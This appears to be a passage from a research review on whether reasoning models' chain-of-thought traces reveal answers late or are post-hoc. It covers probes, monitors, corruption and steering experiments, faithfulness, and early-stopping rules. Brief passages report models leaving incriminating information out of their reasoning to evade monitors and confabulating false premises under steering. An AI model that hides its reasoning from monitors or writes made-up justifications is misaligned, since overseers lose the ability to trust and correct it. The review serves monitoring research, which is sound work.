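Boppana's team don't state how they scored abstentions. They describe all three methods as starting around chance on GPQA, but a monitor that followed its instructions should have abstained nearly every time at that stage. Its accuracy would then have started near zero if abstentions counted as wrong, so either abstentions were given some credit or the monitor guessed anyway. Asking the monitor for a probability for each option would avoid the problem and put its output on the same scale as the probe's.

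The ban on the monitor solving the question itself matters most on easy questions. If a reasoning model is right on 90% of questions and a reader on 85%, both are right on at least 75%, so the reader could predict the model's answer at least that often without seeing the trace. A monitor allowed to solve the questions would have a much smaller gap on MMLU, even with the same traces. OpenAI similarly notes on its alignment blog that a model doing long multiplication may skip writing that 2 × 2 = 4, which makes the trace incomplete but needn't hinder a monitor that knows this too.

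There is still good reason to ban the reader from solving the question, because doing so shows what the answer is likely to be but not whether the model has already reached it. A reader who solves the question would also do badly when the model gets it wrong, which is often when monitoring matters. The comparison measures how much a reader can learn about the answer from the trace alone, and a large gap shows that the reader can learn little from it so far.

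A model can also keep checking an answer it already favours. If a probe is well calibrated, one in ten of its 90% readings will be followed by a different final answer, as happened with the Python question. Boppana and colleagues acknowledge in their post that it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning while confident if only accuracy matters. In the traces that stayed above 90% throughout, no check overturned the answer, but that was clear only after the checks were done. The next section covers whether such checks influence the answer.

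Cases where a model has a reason to withhold something and leaves it out of its reasoning would be better evidence of concealment. Developers test for this separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but this finding comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

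### Uncooperative speakers

Boppana's team explain the gap without assuming that the model intends to hide anything. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation normally follow four maxims: they have evidence for what they say (quality), keep to the point (relation), give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), and speak clearly (manner).

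Reinforcement learning mostly rewards a reasoning model for its final answer. Relevant and well-supported text tends to help with that, so training encourages the first two maxims. It does little to encourage the model to be brief, or to state early that it already favours B. On this account, traces should usually be on topic and not blatantly false, but too long and slow to reveal a conclusion, so a monitor can't assume that they follow all the maxims.

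This explanation fits the "New World Order" trace well, but the team didn't test it by changing how a model is trained. If it is right, a model rewarded for stating its current answer would show a smaller gap on the same questions. The team also notes that the explanation is less useful for traces that give a false reason for an answer, which would break the maxim of quality.

### A second measurement

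Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared activations with text in nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers, instead of training a probe. At the end of each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer's token and counted the model as committed if that probability was above .3. A program separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their score is the share of steps on which these two measures agree.

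In the invented six-step example, the correct answer is B, and its forced-answer probabilities stand in for the lens. They are .25, .50, .30, .88, .93 and .95. If the text first mentions B at step 5, the lens and the text disagree at steps 2 and 4 and agree at the other four, so the score is 4/6 = .67.

The average across all models and benchmarks was .619. It varied widely:

| Benchmark | Lowest model | Highest model |
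|---|---|---|
| ProsQA (planning) | .04 | .37 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | .13 | .92 |
| BBH, logical deduction | .49 | .87 |
| PrOntoQA (symbolic logic) | .50 | .91 |
| BBH, tracking objects | .51 | .90 |
| MATH-500 | .53 | .74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | .70 | .81 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models often commit to an answer well before the text states it. But the remaining 38% of steps also include the opposite case, where the text contains the correct answer and the lens doesn't show it. This can happen as soon as a model lists the options, a step Boppana's monitor was told to ignore. A high score isn't always a good sign either, because the text and the lens also match when neither ever reaches the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B scored .78 on GPQA, yet in another of the team's tests it initially got none of 40 GPQA questions right.

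The lens can also miss an answer that is already in the text. In one maths trace, a model derived a lower bound of 16 at step 2. This was the correct answer, but the lens gave it a probability of 0. The probability rose to 1 only at step 3, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The lens seems to have detected the model stating the answer rather than finding it, a limitation the team acknowledge.

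They sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0%, is "confabulated steps", in which the lens and the text disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than .02. They interpret these steps as text written after the model has committed to an answer, and report that the answer never changed during them. The definition of these steps nearly guarantees that result, since a step that changed the answer would normally move the probability by more than .02.

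About 85% of the confabulated steps were also in traces where the lens did not reach the answer two or more steps before the text did. This is hard to reconcile with the model committing to an answer early and then writing at length. In a sample of 1,704 such steps, the correct answer had an average probability of .85, as the team's interpretation requires, but the sample covers less than 2% of the total.

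Three language models judged 300 traces and agreed with the label from Li's team in only 24% of cases. The team takes this as a sign that readers can't see the problem in the text. But the judges labelled whole traces instead of steps, and 82% of their labels were "premature convergence", meaning that the model committed to an answer before the text showed it. The judges also received summary signals from the lens analysis, so the result doesn't show what a reader of the text alone would notice.

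The study's most useful comparison pairs Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1 distilled models of the same size, which keeps the architecture fixed. Reasoning training had no consistent effect on how well the timing matched. Agreement changed by −.005 at 7 billion parameters, +.056 at 14 billion and −.106 at 32 billion, though the last figure shrinks to −.012 without MMLU-Pro. The mix of mismatch types changed more. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4%, while cases of strong disagreement between the lens and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Reasoning training may therefore affect which kind of mismatch a monitor has to look for.

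Li's team also found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −.42 over 35 combinations of model and benchmark. The correlation is +.09 if the ProsQA benchmark is left out. ProsQA uses invented words such as "wumpus" and "impus", which may share tokens, so the lens could show a high probability for the answer when the next word was actually a different invented word.

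Both studies found that activations can reveal an answer before the text does, and that this depends heavily on the task. They had three distilled models in common. Boppana's team found smaller gaps in smaller models, and Li's team found higher agreement at 7 billion parameters (.72) than at 14 or 32 billion (both .56), although more than half of that difference comes from MMLU-Pro.

Boppana's team and Li's team got different results on questions that mainly test knowledge. Boppana's team found that the text lagged furthest behind the model's answer on these questions, while Li's team found that on MMLU-Pro the text tended to reach the answer before the lens did. Differences in method could account for this. Boppana's team tracked the model's final answer with trained probes and used a monitor to look for signs of a preference, while Li's team tracked the correct answer with an untrained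 lens and searched the text for a matching string. Running both methods on the same traces would show whether the different results come from the models or the measurements.

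## When are later reasoning steps post-hoc?

Later steps are post-hoc if the answer was already fixed when the model wrote them. A flat answer trajectory is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it shows that the model could give its answer from the prefix alone, but not whether the later steps would have corrected a mistake in the prefix.

### Checks that find no error

In the invented six-step example, suppose again that steps 5 and 6 recheck the arithmetic of step 4. If the arithmetic is right, the curve stays almost flat whether these steps can catch an error or only read like a check. The two cases would produce different curves only if the arithmetic were wrong.

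Such cases may be rare. Suppose that 5% of traces have a wrong answer before the check, and that the check corrects 80% of these and never changes a right answer. The check then raises accuracy from 95% to 99%, but the answer stays the same in 96% of traces. In a sample of 50 traces, there is a 13% chance that no answer changes.

Defining the commitment point as the last change of answer makes this worse, because any check that changes the answer moves the commitment point to that check or later. The text after the commitment point can therefore contain only checks that left the answer unchanged, however good the model is at checking.

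To separate idle text from a check that happened to pass, a researcher has to look at traces with errors in them:

| Test | Result if the check is idle | Result if the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Put an error before the check and keep the check's text | The answer stays wrong | The right answer returns |
| Put an error in the trace and let the model continue | The model builds on the error | The model finds and corrects it |
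| Rewrite the check so that it reports an error | The answer stays the same | The answer changes, or the model checks again |
| Collect traces where the model made an error itself | The answer stays wrong | The model corrects some answers |

Rewriting the check to report a false error gives the least clear result, because a model that keeps its right answer may have ignored the check or may have noticed that the error wasn't real. Using natural errors avoids artificial text, but these errors come mostly from harder questions, where checking is also harder.

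Zhou's team ran a version of the test in which the model continues, using the false corrections described earlier. The small model they studied nearly always recovered the right answer when it could continue reasoning, even though its trajectory would mostly have been flat from that point without the inserted correction. The model recovered by writing new text, so this doesn't show that the checks in the original traces were working.

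### Corrupting the trace on either side of commitment

Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before and after their commitment boundary, the sentence with the largest jump in confidence. They used gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and changed a fixed share of the number tokens by between 1 and 5 in either direction. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and altered numbers there. In the other, they kept the full trace and altered only the numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer. The table shows how often it still matched the original:

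| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary, later text deleted | Altered after the boundary, earlier text intact |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Both figures would be 100% if no numbers were altered. Scalena's team conclude that the later steps are "epiphenomenal", meaning they accompany the answer without influencing it.

But the conditions differ in more than the location of the corrupted text. When the team corrupted the later text, they left the reasoning that led to the answer intact, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they also deleted everything after it, including any recheck or restatement that might have corrected the error. The earlier text would therefore look more important even if the model relied on both parts equally. A fairer comparison would add a condition with corrupted text before the boundary and intact text after it. If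 the model still often gave the right answer, that would show that the later text can support it alone.

The later text also has some influence on the answer. If the model ignored it, altering its numbers would never change the answer, but altering half of them did so in 28% of runs. Some of this effect is probably copying. If the model always repeated the last number in the trace, and that number was the answer written as a single token, it would lose the answer in about 20% of runs at the lower alteration rate and 50% at the higher one. The actual losses were 5% and 28%, so the model seems to have used the later text somewhat without simply copying its last number.

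Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later steps are useless. They measured only the effect on a forced answer. The steps might still calibrate the model's confidence, help with follow-up questions, or matter when the model samples its text differently. They might also have served a purpose during training that isn't visible in a single run.

### Scoring each step by its effect

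A better test of a check is to corrupt what comes before it and see whether the check corrects the answer. *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for individual steps. In two of its examples, the numbers before a correct check are altered. The model gives a wrong answer despite the check in one example, but uses the check to recover the right answer in the other. A reader could not have told from the original traces which check worked.

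Their True-Thinking Score combines two effects on the probability of the final answer y. Let s be a step, C the steps before it, and s′ and C′ the same text with small changes to its numbers:

necessity = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

All four probabilities come from forcing an answer immediately after the step. Here are invented values for a check that works and one that is idle:

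| | P(y given C, s) | P(y given C, s′) | P(y given C′, s) | P(y given C′, s′) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working check | .930 | .926 | .700 | .100 | .302 |
| Idle check | .930 | .926 | .102 | .100 | .003 |

The checks look identical when the earlier steps are intact. Only the corrupted context separates them.

Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is .005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this definition, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, the average score was about .03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above .3. High- and low-scoring steps alternated within the same trace, so the low-scoring steps weren't confined to the end.

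However, a low score doesn't always mean that a step has no effect on the answer. As with other scores based on forced answers, an early step can score near zero even if all the later reasoning depends on it. This may be why most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and why later steps scored higher on average. The sufficiency test is also hard to pass, because one intact step has to restore the answer while the numbers in all earlier steps are wrong. A step that checks a single intermediate result could hardly do that, even if the model attended closely to it.

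Zhao's team then removed steps from the traces and asked the model to answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost it quickly when the team removed high-scoring steps. So the model can do without the low-scoring steps as a group, at least once the rest of the trace exists. But the remaining steps may include the one that states the answer, so the test can't show that the model would have reached that answer without the removed steps.

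Training on shortened traces is a stronger test, because the model has to find new answers without the missing steps. The team trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of each removed. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average trace shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but these figures give 33%.

The team also tried to make a model use correct checks that it had ignored in favour of earlier errors. They subtracted the average activations of low-scoring steps from those of high-scoring steps to get a direction. Adding this direction to a step's activations, a method called steering, made the model attend more to that step. Steering the ignored checks at the best layer recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. The information in these checks was therefore usable, and whether the model used it depended on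 its internal state as well as on the text.

### Does influence fade towards the end?

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* asks where in a chain a corrupted step does the most harm. For each chain, the experiment introduces an error at one step, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, deletes all later steps, and measures the model's preference for the correct answer. This preference, the margin, is the raw score of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The measure is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

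NLDD = 100 × (margin with clean chain − margin with corrupted chain) / |margin with clean chain|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. The paper calls the step with the highest average NLDD, leaving out the opening step, the "reasoning horizon", and places it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain. It tested three instruction-tuned models with 100 examples per task:

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
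|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n (matching brackets) | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

These positions range from 63% to 100% of the way through the chain. In two of the nine cases the horizon is the last step, so no steps follow it. In the other seven, later steps have less influence by definition, because the horizon is the highest point of the curve. The size of the drop is more informative. On GSM8K, NLDD fell to nearly zero at the end of the chain.

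Like a flat trajectory, a score near zero is ambiguous. According to the paper, it can mean either that the model relies little on the step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. A high score shortly before the end may partly reflect the model copying a wrong total from the last line.

The most surprising result is that Gemma had an average NLDD of −52.5 on PrOntoQA while answering 99% of the questions correctly. The negative value means that, on average, corrupting a step shifted its output further towards the correct answer. The paper interprets this as the reasoning interfering with an answer the model had already computed. But the kind of corruption used may be responsible instead. In one example, "Every wumpus is a zumpus" becomes "No wumpus is a zumpus". The added negation could push a model towards answering "false", which would look like an improvement wherever "false"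 is correct. Separate results for questions whose answer is "true" and those whose answer is "false" would show whether this explains the negative score.

Llama and DeepSeek had positive scores on the same task, 20.6 and 84.3 according to the paper's tables, although its text swaps the two. Three models of similar size responded very differently to the same corruptions, which makes it hard to argue that there is a general point after which reasoning stops mattering.

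### Answers that exist before the reasoning

If the model has its answer before writing anything, the whole trace might be post-hoc. In the 2026 workshop paper *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the last token before the reasoning, then tested whether the direction the probes found could change the answer. An earlier section described the probe from the paper's fuller version, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.

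They used five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers. The models had to spot anachronisms, judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises, judge whether an action was socially acceptable, or decide whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The team also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses per model and task, either with an ellipsis or with a version that another model had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer. These are the averages over the five models:

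| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answer changes with reasoning removed | Answer changes with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78%, 80% | .996 | 7% | 68% |
| Logical deduction | 69%, 78% | .748 | 6% | 32% |
| Social acceptability | 86%, 86% | .996 | 1% | 18% |
| Sport | 72%, 82% | .910 | 24% | 36% |

The probes worked best where reasoning added little accuracy, as we would expect if the models already had their answers. However, a flat trajectory doesn't prove that the reasoning has no influence on the answer. In the anachronism results, removing the reasoning hardly ever changed the answer, but misleading reasoning changed it in about two thirds of cases.

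On logical deduction, removing the reasoning changed only 6% of answers, even though the probes predicted the answers poorly. The activations may have held the answer in a form that a linear probe couldn't decode, or the models may have computed it in the few forward passes after the ellipsis.

#### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the models used the answers that the probes could read, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction w to the activations at one layer, for every token the model wrote:

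new activation = activation + α × w

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". They report that steering correct responses towards the wrong answer flipped over 50% of them. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w.

The 50% figure means little without that control, because a model disrupted enough to guess between two options would also flip half its answers. Strong random steering did approach 50%. Steering along w was more effective than random steering for every model and task. The gap was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering had less effect. The fuller version of the paper drops the 50% figure from its abstract and emphasises the comparison with random steering.

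The team had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning in flipped responses. Two kinds of failure interested them most:

- **Non-entailment**: the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.
- **Confabulation**: the model invents a false premise that supports the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

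The paper shows the rates by task only as curves, but it also gives the labels for a random sample of 200 cases. Of these, 40 were non-entailment (20%) and 47 were confabulation (24%). Another 108 (54%) had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, and the judge labelled the remaining 5 as sound. When the judge classified the same cases again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

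An earlier pilot of this experiment, which used only Gemma 2 9B, found a different mix. Of the 69 flipped responses on the sport questions at a fixed steering strength, 34 were non-entailment, 31 were confabulation and four were neither. Incoherent responses became more common with stronger steering and were most frequent on logical deduction, so the later experiment's wider range of tasks and strengths probably explains much of the difference.

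The two failures suggest different routes from an early answer to the final one. In confabulation, the steered answer appears to shape the text, which then supports it. In non-entailment, the answer changes even though the text contradicts the new answer, so something other than the written reasoning must have changed it. But the researchers steered every token, including the answer, so they may simply have made the model more likely to write "implausible" at the end. To rule this out, they would have to stop steering before the answer begins, which they leave to future work.

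The apparent confabulation may instead be an accurate report of reasoning from a false belief, if steering changes what the model takes to be true about Messi. The team argue that the false premises fit the steered answer too well to come from general confusion. That is a good argument against random damage, but steering along a direction that means roughly "plausible" could still distort the recall of facts consistently.

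#### Do the results extend to reasoning models?

These models followed four worked examples in the prompt and wrote a few sentences on questions that often needed only one or two facts. In a single forward pass, a model can recall whether Messi plays basketball but can't solve a long competition problem, so its activations before the trace may not contain the answer to such a problem.

Training that rewards a model for correct answers after long traces should also make the answer depend more on the text of the trace. The direction at the last token of the prompt may be only weakly related to the model's state thousands of tokens later.

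The paper's one test of a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, supports this caution. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above .9. Even on anachronisms, steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect compared with random directions. This could mean that gpt-oss-20b relies more on its trace, or only that this form of steering doesn't work on it.

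The paper still predicts post-hoc reasoning in such models, because it can be efficient. If a model is confident and usually right, working everything out again wastes computation, and returning to its first answer may be better than following a later mistake. Post-hoc reasoning does harm, however, when the first answer is wrong.

### Does an early answer make the trace unfaithful?

In several of these experiments, researchers corrupt the reasoning and treat an unchanged answer as a bad sign. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects that this tests whether the answer depends on the text alone, and that such dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

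A trace can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the same internal computation can produce both. For an easy question, the model may work out the answer in one pass and then write a correct account of how it did so. Changing that account wouldn't change the answer. Dependence doesn't guarantee faithfulness either, because the answer can depend on the text in a way that a reader wouldn't expect. The text might argue for A on one ground while carrying a hidden signal that leads the model to A for a different reason. Whether the model had its answer in advance is therefore a separate question from whether its trace is faithful, as the first section noted.

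nostalgebraist illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. An experimenter asks you which language people mostly speak in Paris, then takes control of your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control just in time to finish the sentence. If you say "French", you contradict your own stated reasoning and count as unfaithful. If you say "Italian", you pass the test by saying something you know to be false. A corrupted trace puts a model in the same position, and its choice may reveal little about the traces it writes by itself.

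When given misleading reasoning, the models that Cox's team studied mostly gave the equivalent of "Italian" on anachronisms and the equivalent of "French" on social acceptability. A high rate of unchanged answers could therefore just as easily mean that a model knows the subject well as that its reasoning doesn't affect its answers.

One reply is that the tests support a more modest claim. Lanham and colleagues say only that if the reasoning doesn't change the answer, there is no strong reason to expect it to be faithful. An accurate account of how the model reached its answer and a made-up one would both leave the answer unchanged, so a reader needs other evidence to tell them apart. The confabulated premises in the steering experiment show that a model can make up reasoning, although the experiment put it under artificial pressure.

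Researchers also disagree about traces that leave something out. They often call a trace unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since no short text can describe everything that influenced the answer. In some models, more than half of the traces flagged this way were faithful by other measures. Experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggest that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models, even if they don't contain everything (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025).

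The strongest reason nostalgebraist gives for trusting traces is that a model can do only so much in a single forward pass. On a hard problem, the text is therefore part of the computation, and reading it shows some of that computation directly. This argument supports trusting the steps that lead to the answer. It gives much less support for trusting text the model writes after it could already answer correctly, because the model no longer needs that text to reach the answer.

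## Can reasoning stop once the answer has settled?

If a model's answer is fixed before its trace ends, a developer should be able to stop the trace at that point with almost no loss of accuracy, which researchers call early exit. This is a demanding test of the measurements described so far, because a commitment point is defined in hindsight, while a stopping rule must rely only on the prefix.

### Three kinds of stopping rule

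The simplest rule forces an answer at intervals and stops the reasoning once the same answer has come up several times in a row. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) show in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* why the number of repeats is hard to choose. They asked Qwen3-32B how old a person would be in ten years. The correct answer was 109, and the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens.

| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
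|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping after two identical answers would end the reasoning after 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is the person's present age. Requiring three would give the right answer, but only at token 1,024, when the model had almost finished.

Each forced answer here took four or five tokens. If the software can branch from its cache, stopping at token 768 costs 768 tokens of reasoning plus 28 for six forced answers. Without a cache, the developer has to send the question and the trace so far again for every forced answer, and once more each time the reasoning resumes. Dong's team price a re-sent token at about a quarter of a generated one in that case. With a prompt of 50 tokens (an assumed length), stopping at 768 costs the equivalent of

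768 + 28 + 0.25 × [(6 × 50 + 2,048) + (5 × 50 + 1,280)] ≈ 1,766 tokens

where 2,048 is the total length of the six prefixes and 1,280 the total for the five after which reasoning resumed. Letting the model finish costs only 1,065.

The second kind of rule stops when the entropy over the answers is low. It also needs a forced answer, but only the probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write the answer out. Adaptive Think, the method proposed in *Think or Not?*, checks after every step whether

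(1/l) × Σ −P(a) × log₂ P(a) ≤ α / (e × ln 2)

Here l is the number of possible answers, and 1/(e × ln 2), about 0.53, is the largest value a single term of the sum can take. The developer sets α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α makes the rule stricter. With four options and α = 0.1, total entropy has to fall to 0.21 bits. In the invented six-step example it is still 0.36 bits after the last step, so the rule would never stop the trace. With α = 0.2 it would stop at step 6, and with α = 0.3 at step 5.

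The third kind of rule uses a probe, which takes almost no compute to run, but the developer needs access to the activations and labelled traces for training. Scalena et al. and Datta et al. get their labels by forcing answers throughout the training traces. Their probes only decide when to stop, and the model then gives a forced answer. Boppana et al. instead return the probe's own prediction, which works only if there is a fixed list of options.

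### Detecting the commitment boundary

Scalena's team trained their probe for the three stages (no guess, intermediate guess and final guess) on half of the MATH-500 traces. It fires after k sentences in a row that it classifies as a final guess. These are the results on held-out MATH-500 traces with k = 2:

| Model | Boundary detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Median delay, as a share of the trace | Tokens saved (median) |
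|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92% | 6% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| gemma-4-26B | 62% | 16% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 2% | 0% | 19% | 48% |

The probe saved the most tokens on gemma-4-26B, although it was least reliable there. It saved so many because that model settles on an answer so early that even a late stop saves many tokens.

The paper defines a detection as a firing within two sentences of the boundary. But on the three benchmarks that the probe wasn't trained on, it detected 98% to 99% of gemma's boundaries with a median delay of 25% to 36% of the trace. Two sentences make up that much only in a very short trace, so the detection rate probably includes late firings. Early firings, which matter more for accuracy, reached 20% for gpt-oss-20b and 21% for Qwen3-14B on the worst of these benchmarks.

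With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final guess" (k = 1) kept 89% of the accuracy of full reasoning and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. The probe did better than cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, which lowered accuracy from 80% to as little as 57%. That baseline can't be used in practice, because the length of a trace is unknown until it ends, but the comparison shows that the probe responds to differences between traces.

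The same probe transferred unevenly to other benchmarks. It saved 25% of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% on GPQA-Diamond, but only 6% on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%.

### The results side by side

| Study and rule | Model and benchmark | Tokens saved | Result | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues, probe at 95% | DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | 97% of full accuracy | Correct answer |
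| Boppana and colleagues, probe at 80% | DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 50% | 97% of full accuracy | Correct answer |
| Scalena and colleagues, probe, k = 5 | gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 26% | 98% of full accuracy | Correct answer |
| Datta and colleagues, probe | Qwen3-4B, multiple choice and numeric | About 500 per query | Accuracy drop under 2% | Correct answer |
| Datta and colleagues, probe | Qwen3-4B, search queries | 100 per query | Similarity of about .98 | Model's own full-trace query |
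| *Think or Not?*, entropy | QwQ-32B, six benchmarks | 50.8% | Accuracy up 0.8 points | Correct answer |

Boppana's team report different figures in their abstract, with 80% of tokens saved on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. The figures differ because they correspond to different confidence thresholds. A lower threshold stops traces earlier, which saves more tokens but risks more errors. The abstract's MMLU figure therefore implies a threshold below 95%, and its GPQA figure implies one above 80%. The thresholds in the table seem to have been chosen on the same test questions used to measure accuracy, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance.

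*Think or Not?* reports a 1.10% gain in accuracy for QwQ-32B, but this is an average relative gain, and the average in percentage points is 0.83. The gain is also fragile. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B got one more answer right out of 150 (five runs of 30 problems), which raised accuracy from 70.67% to 71.33%. With a distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 81.1% to 79.4% at α = 0.1 and to 74.6% at α = 0.3. Even looser thresholds lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on the ProntoQA logic problems from almost 100% to 71.6%.

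Datta's team trained a linear probe to predict whether the current forced answer matches the final one. On numeric problems, saving 1,000 tokens instead of 500 raised the accuracy loss to about 4%. A single probe trained on all their tasks did about as well as separate probes for each task.

Nearly all these results compare the model's answers with the correct answer, so they are only indirect evidence that the model's answer had settled. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out and leave accuracy unchanged. To test this directly, a study would have to report how often the early answer matches the model's own final answer.

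### Questions lost and questions gained

Dong and colleagues separate the two kinds of change. For any stopping rule,

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy with early exit = share of questions lost − share gained

Early exit loses a question if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but incorrectly when stopped early. It gains a question in the reverse case, for example by stopping on a right answer that the model would later have abandoned. Early exit raises accuracy when it gains more questions than it loses.

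In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of each reasoning trace and forced a distilled 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer MATH-500 problems from it. With 75% of the trace, the model kept over 90% of its right answers. With half, it kept about three quarters, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right, and the share that did so rose as the traces got shorter. They conclude that too much reasoning sometimes misleads the model.

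The gains can't make up for the losses here, because the model has few wrong answers to correct. Dong's team measured an accuracy of 88.6% for the same model on the same benchmark. At that accuracy, losing a quarter of the right answers lowers accuracy by about 22 percentage points, while correcting every wrong answer would raise it by only 11. Some of the corrections may also be luck, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed.

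A small change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Suppose full reasoning gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and early exit gets 30 of those wrong but 25 others right. Accuracy falls by half a percentage point, but 30 questions get a wrong answer that the model would have corrected if it had kept reasoning. In Boppana's question about Python, for example, a rule with a 90% threshold would have returned B, which the model later dropped for C. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a small share of such errors may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical uses.

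### Comparisons on common benchmarks

The results above come from different models and benchmarks, and most were reported by the people who designed the stopping rules. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten existing methods on five models. They saved one full trace per question and applied every method to it, so differences between the methods' results couldn't come from random variation between traces. They also counted the tokens used to decide when to stop.

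The table shows accuracy in percent for gpt-oss-20b, followed by Qwen3.5-9B. I​t includes one or two methods of each kind.

| | Maths and science | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1, 51.3 | 38.5, 35.6 | 53.6, 58.7 |
| Answer Convergence (repeated answers) | 74.1, 72.1 | not tested | 60.9, 59.5 |
| EntroCut (entropy) | 77.3, 74.1 | 47.8, 38.5 | 59.5, 58.5 |
| DEER (confidence in a trial answer) | 77.3, 74.0 | 52.8, 44.5 | 59.4, 58.1 |
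| Thought Calibration (probe) | 66.1, 51.9 | 45.8, 38.8 | 60.2, 42.3 |
| Full reasoning | 82.4, 82.1 | 51.0, 53.0 | 61.1, 63.5 |
| Best budget in hindsight | 89.4, 89.1 | 62.4, 62.4 | 70.3, 74.3 |

On maths and science, these four methods lost between 5 and 30 percentage points, far more than the designers of stopping rules usually report. On Qwen3.5-9B, the probe method did little better than no reasoning at all. No method was best throughout. The large losses may be partly because Nguyen's team used default settings for the methods that need no training, and trained the probe methods only on maths. The comparison therefore shows how well the methods work without tuning for each model and task.

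The last row uses the answer key to pick, for each question, the smallest token budget that gave a correct answer. It beats full reasoning everywhere, which suggests that a perfect stopping rule could save tokens and raise accuracy. But some of this advantage is luck, because a model that guesses six times on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). Nguyen's team therefore ran a separate test, sampling eight answers at each of several random points in a trace. Accuracy sometimes fell at later points by more than sampling noise could explain, so some of the changes from right to wrong are real.

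They also found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer after a forced stop. A similar effect may explain why, in *Think or Not?*, QwQ-32B still used 13,291 tokens on average when told to answer AIME problems without deep thinking, compared with 14,596 normally. In some cases where early exit gave the right answer, the shortened trace supported it less well than the full one.

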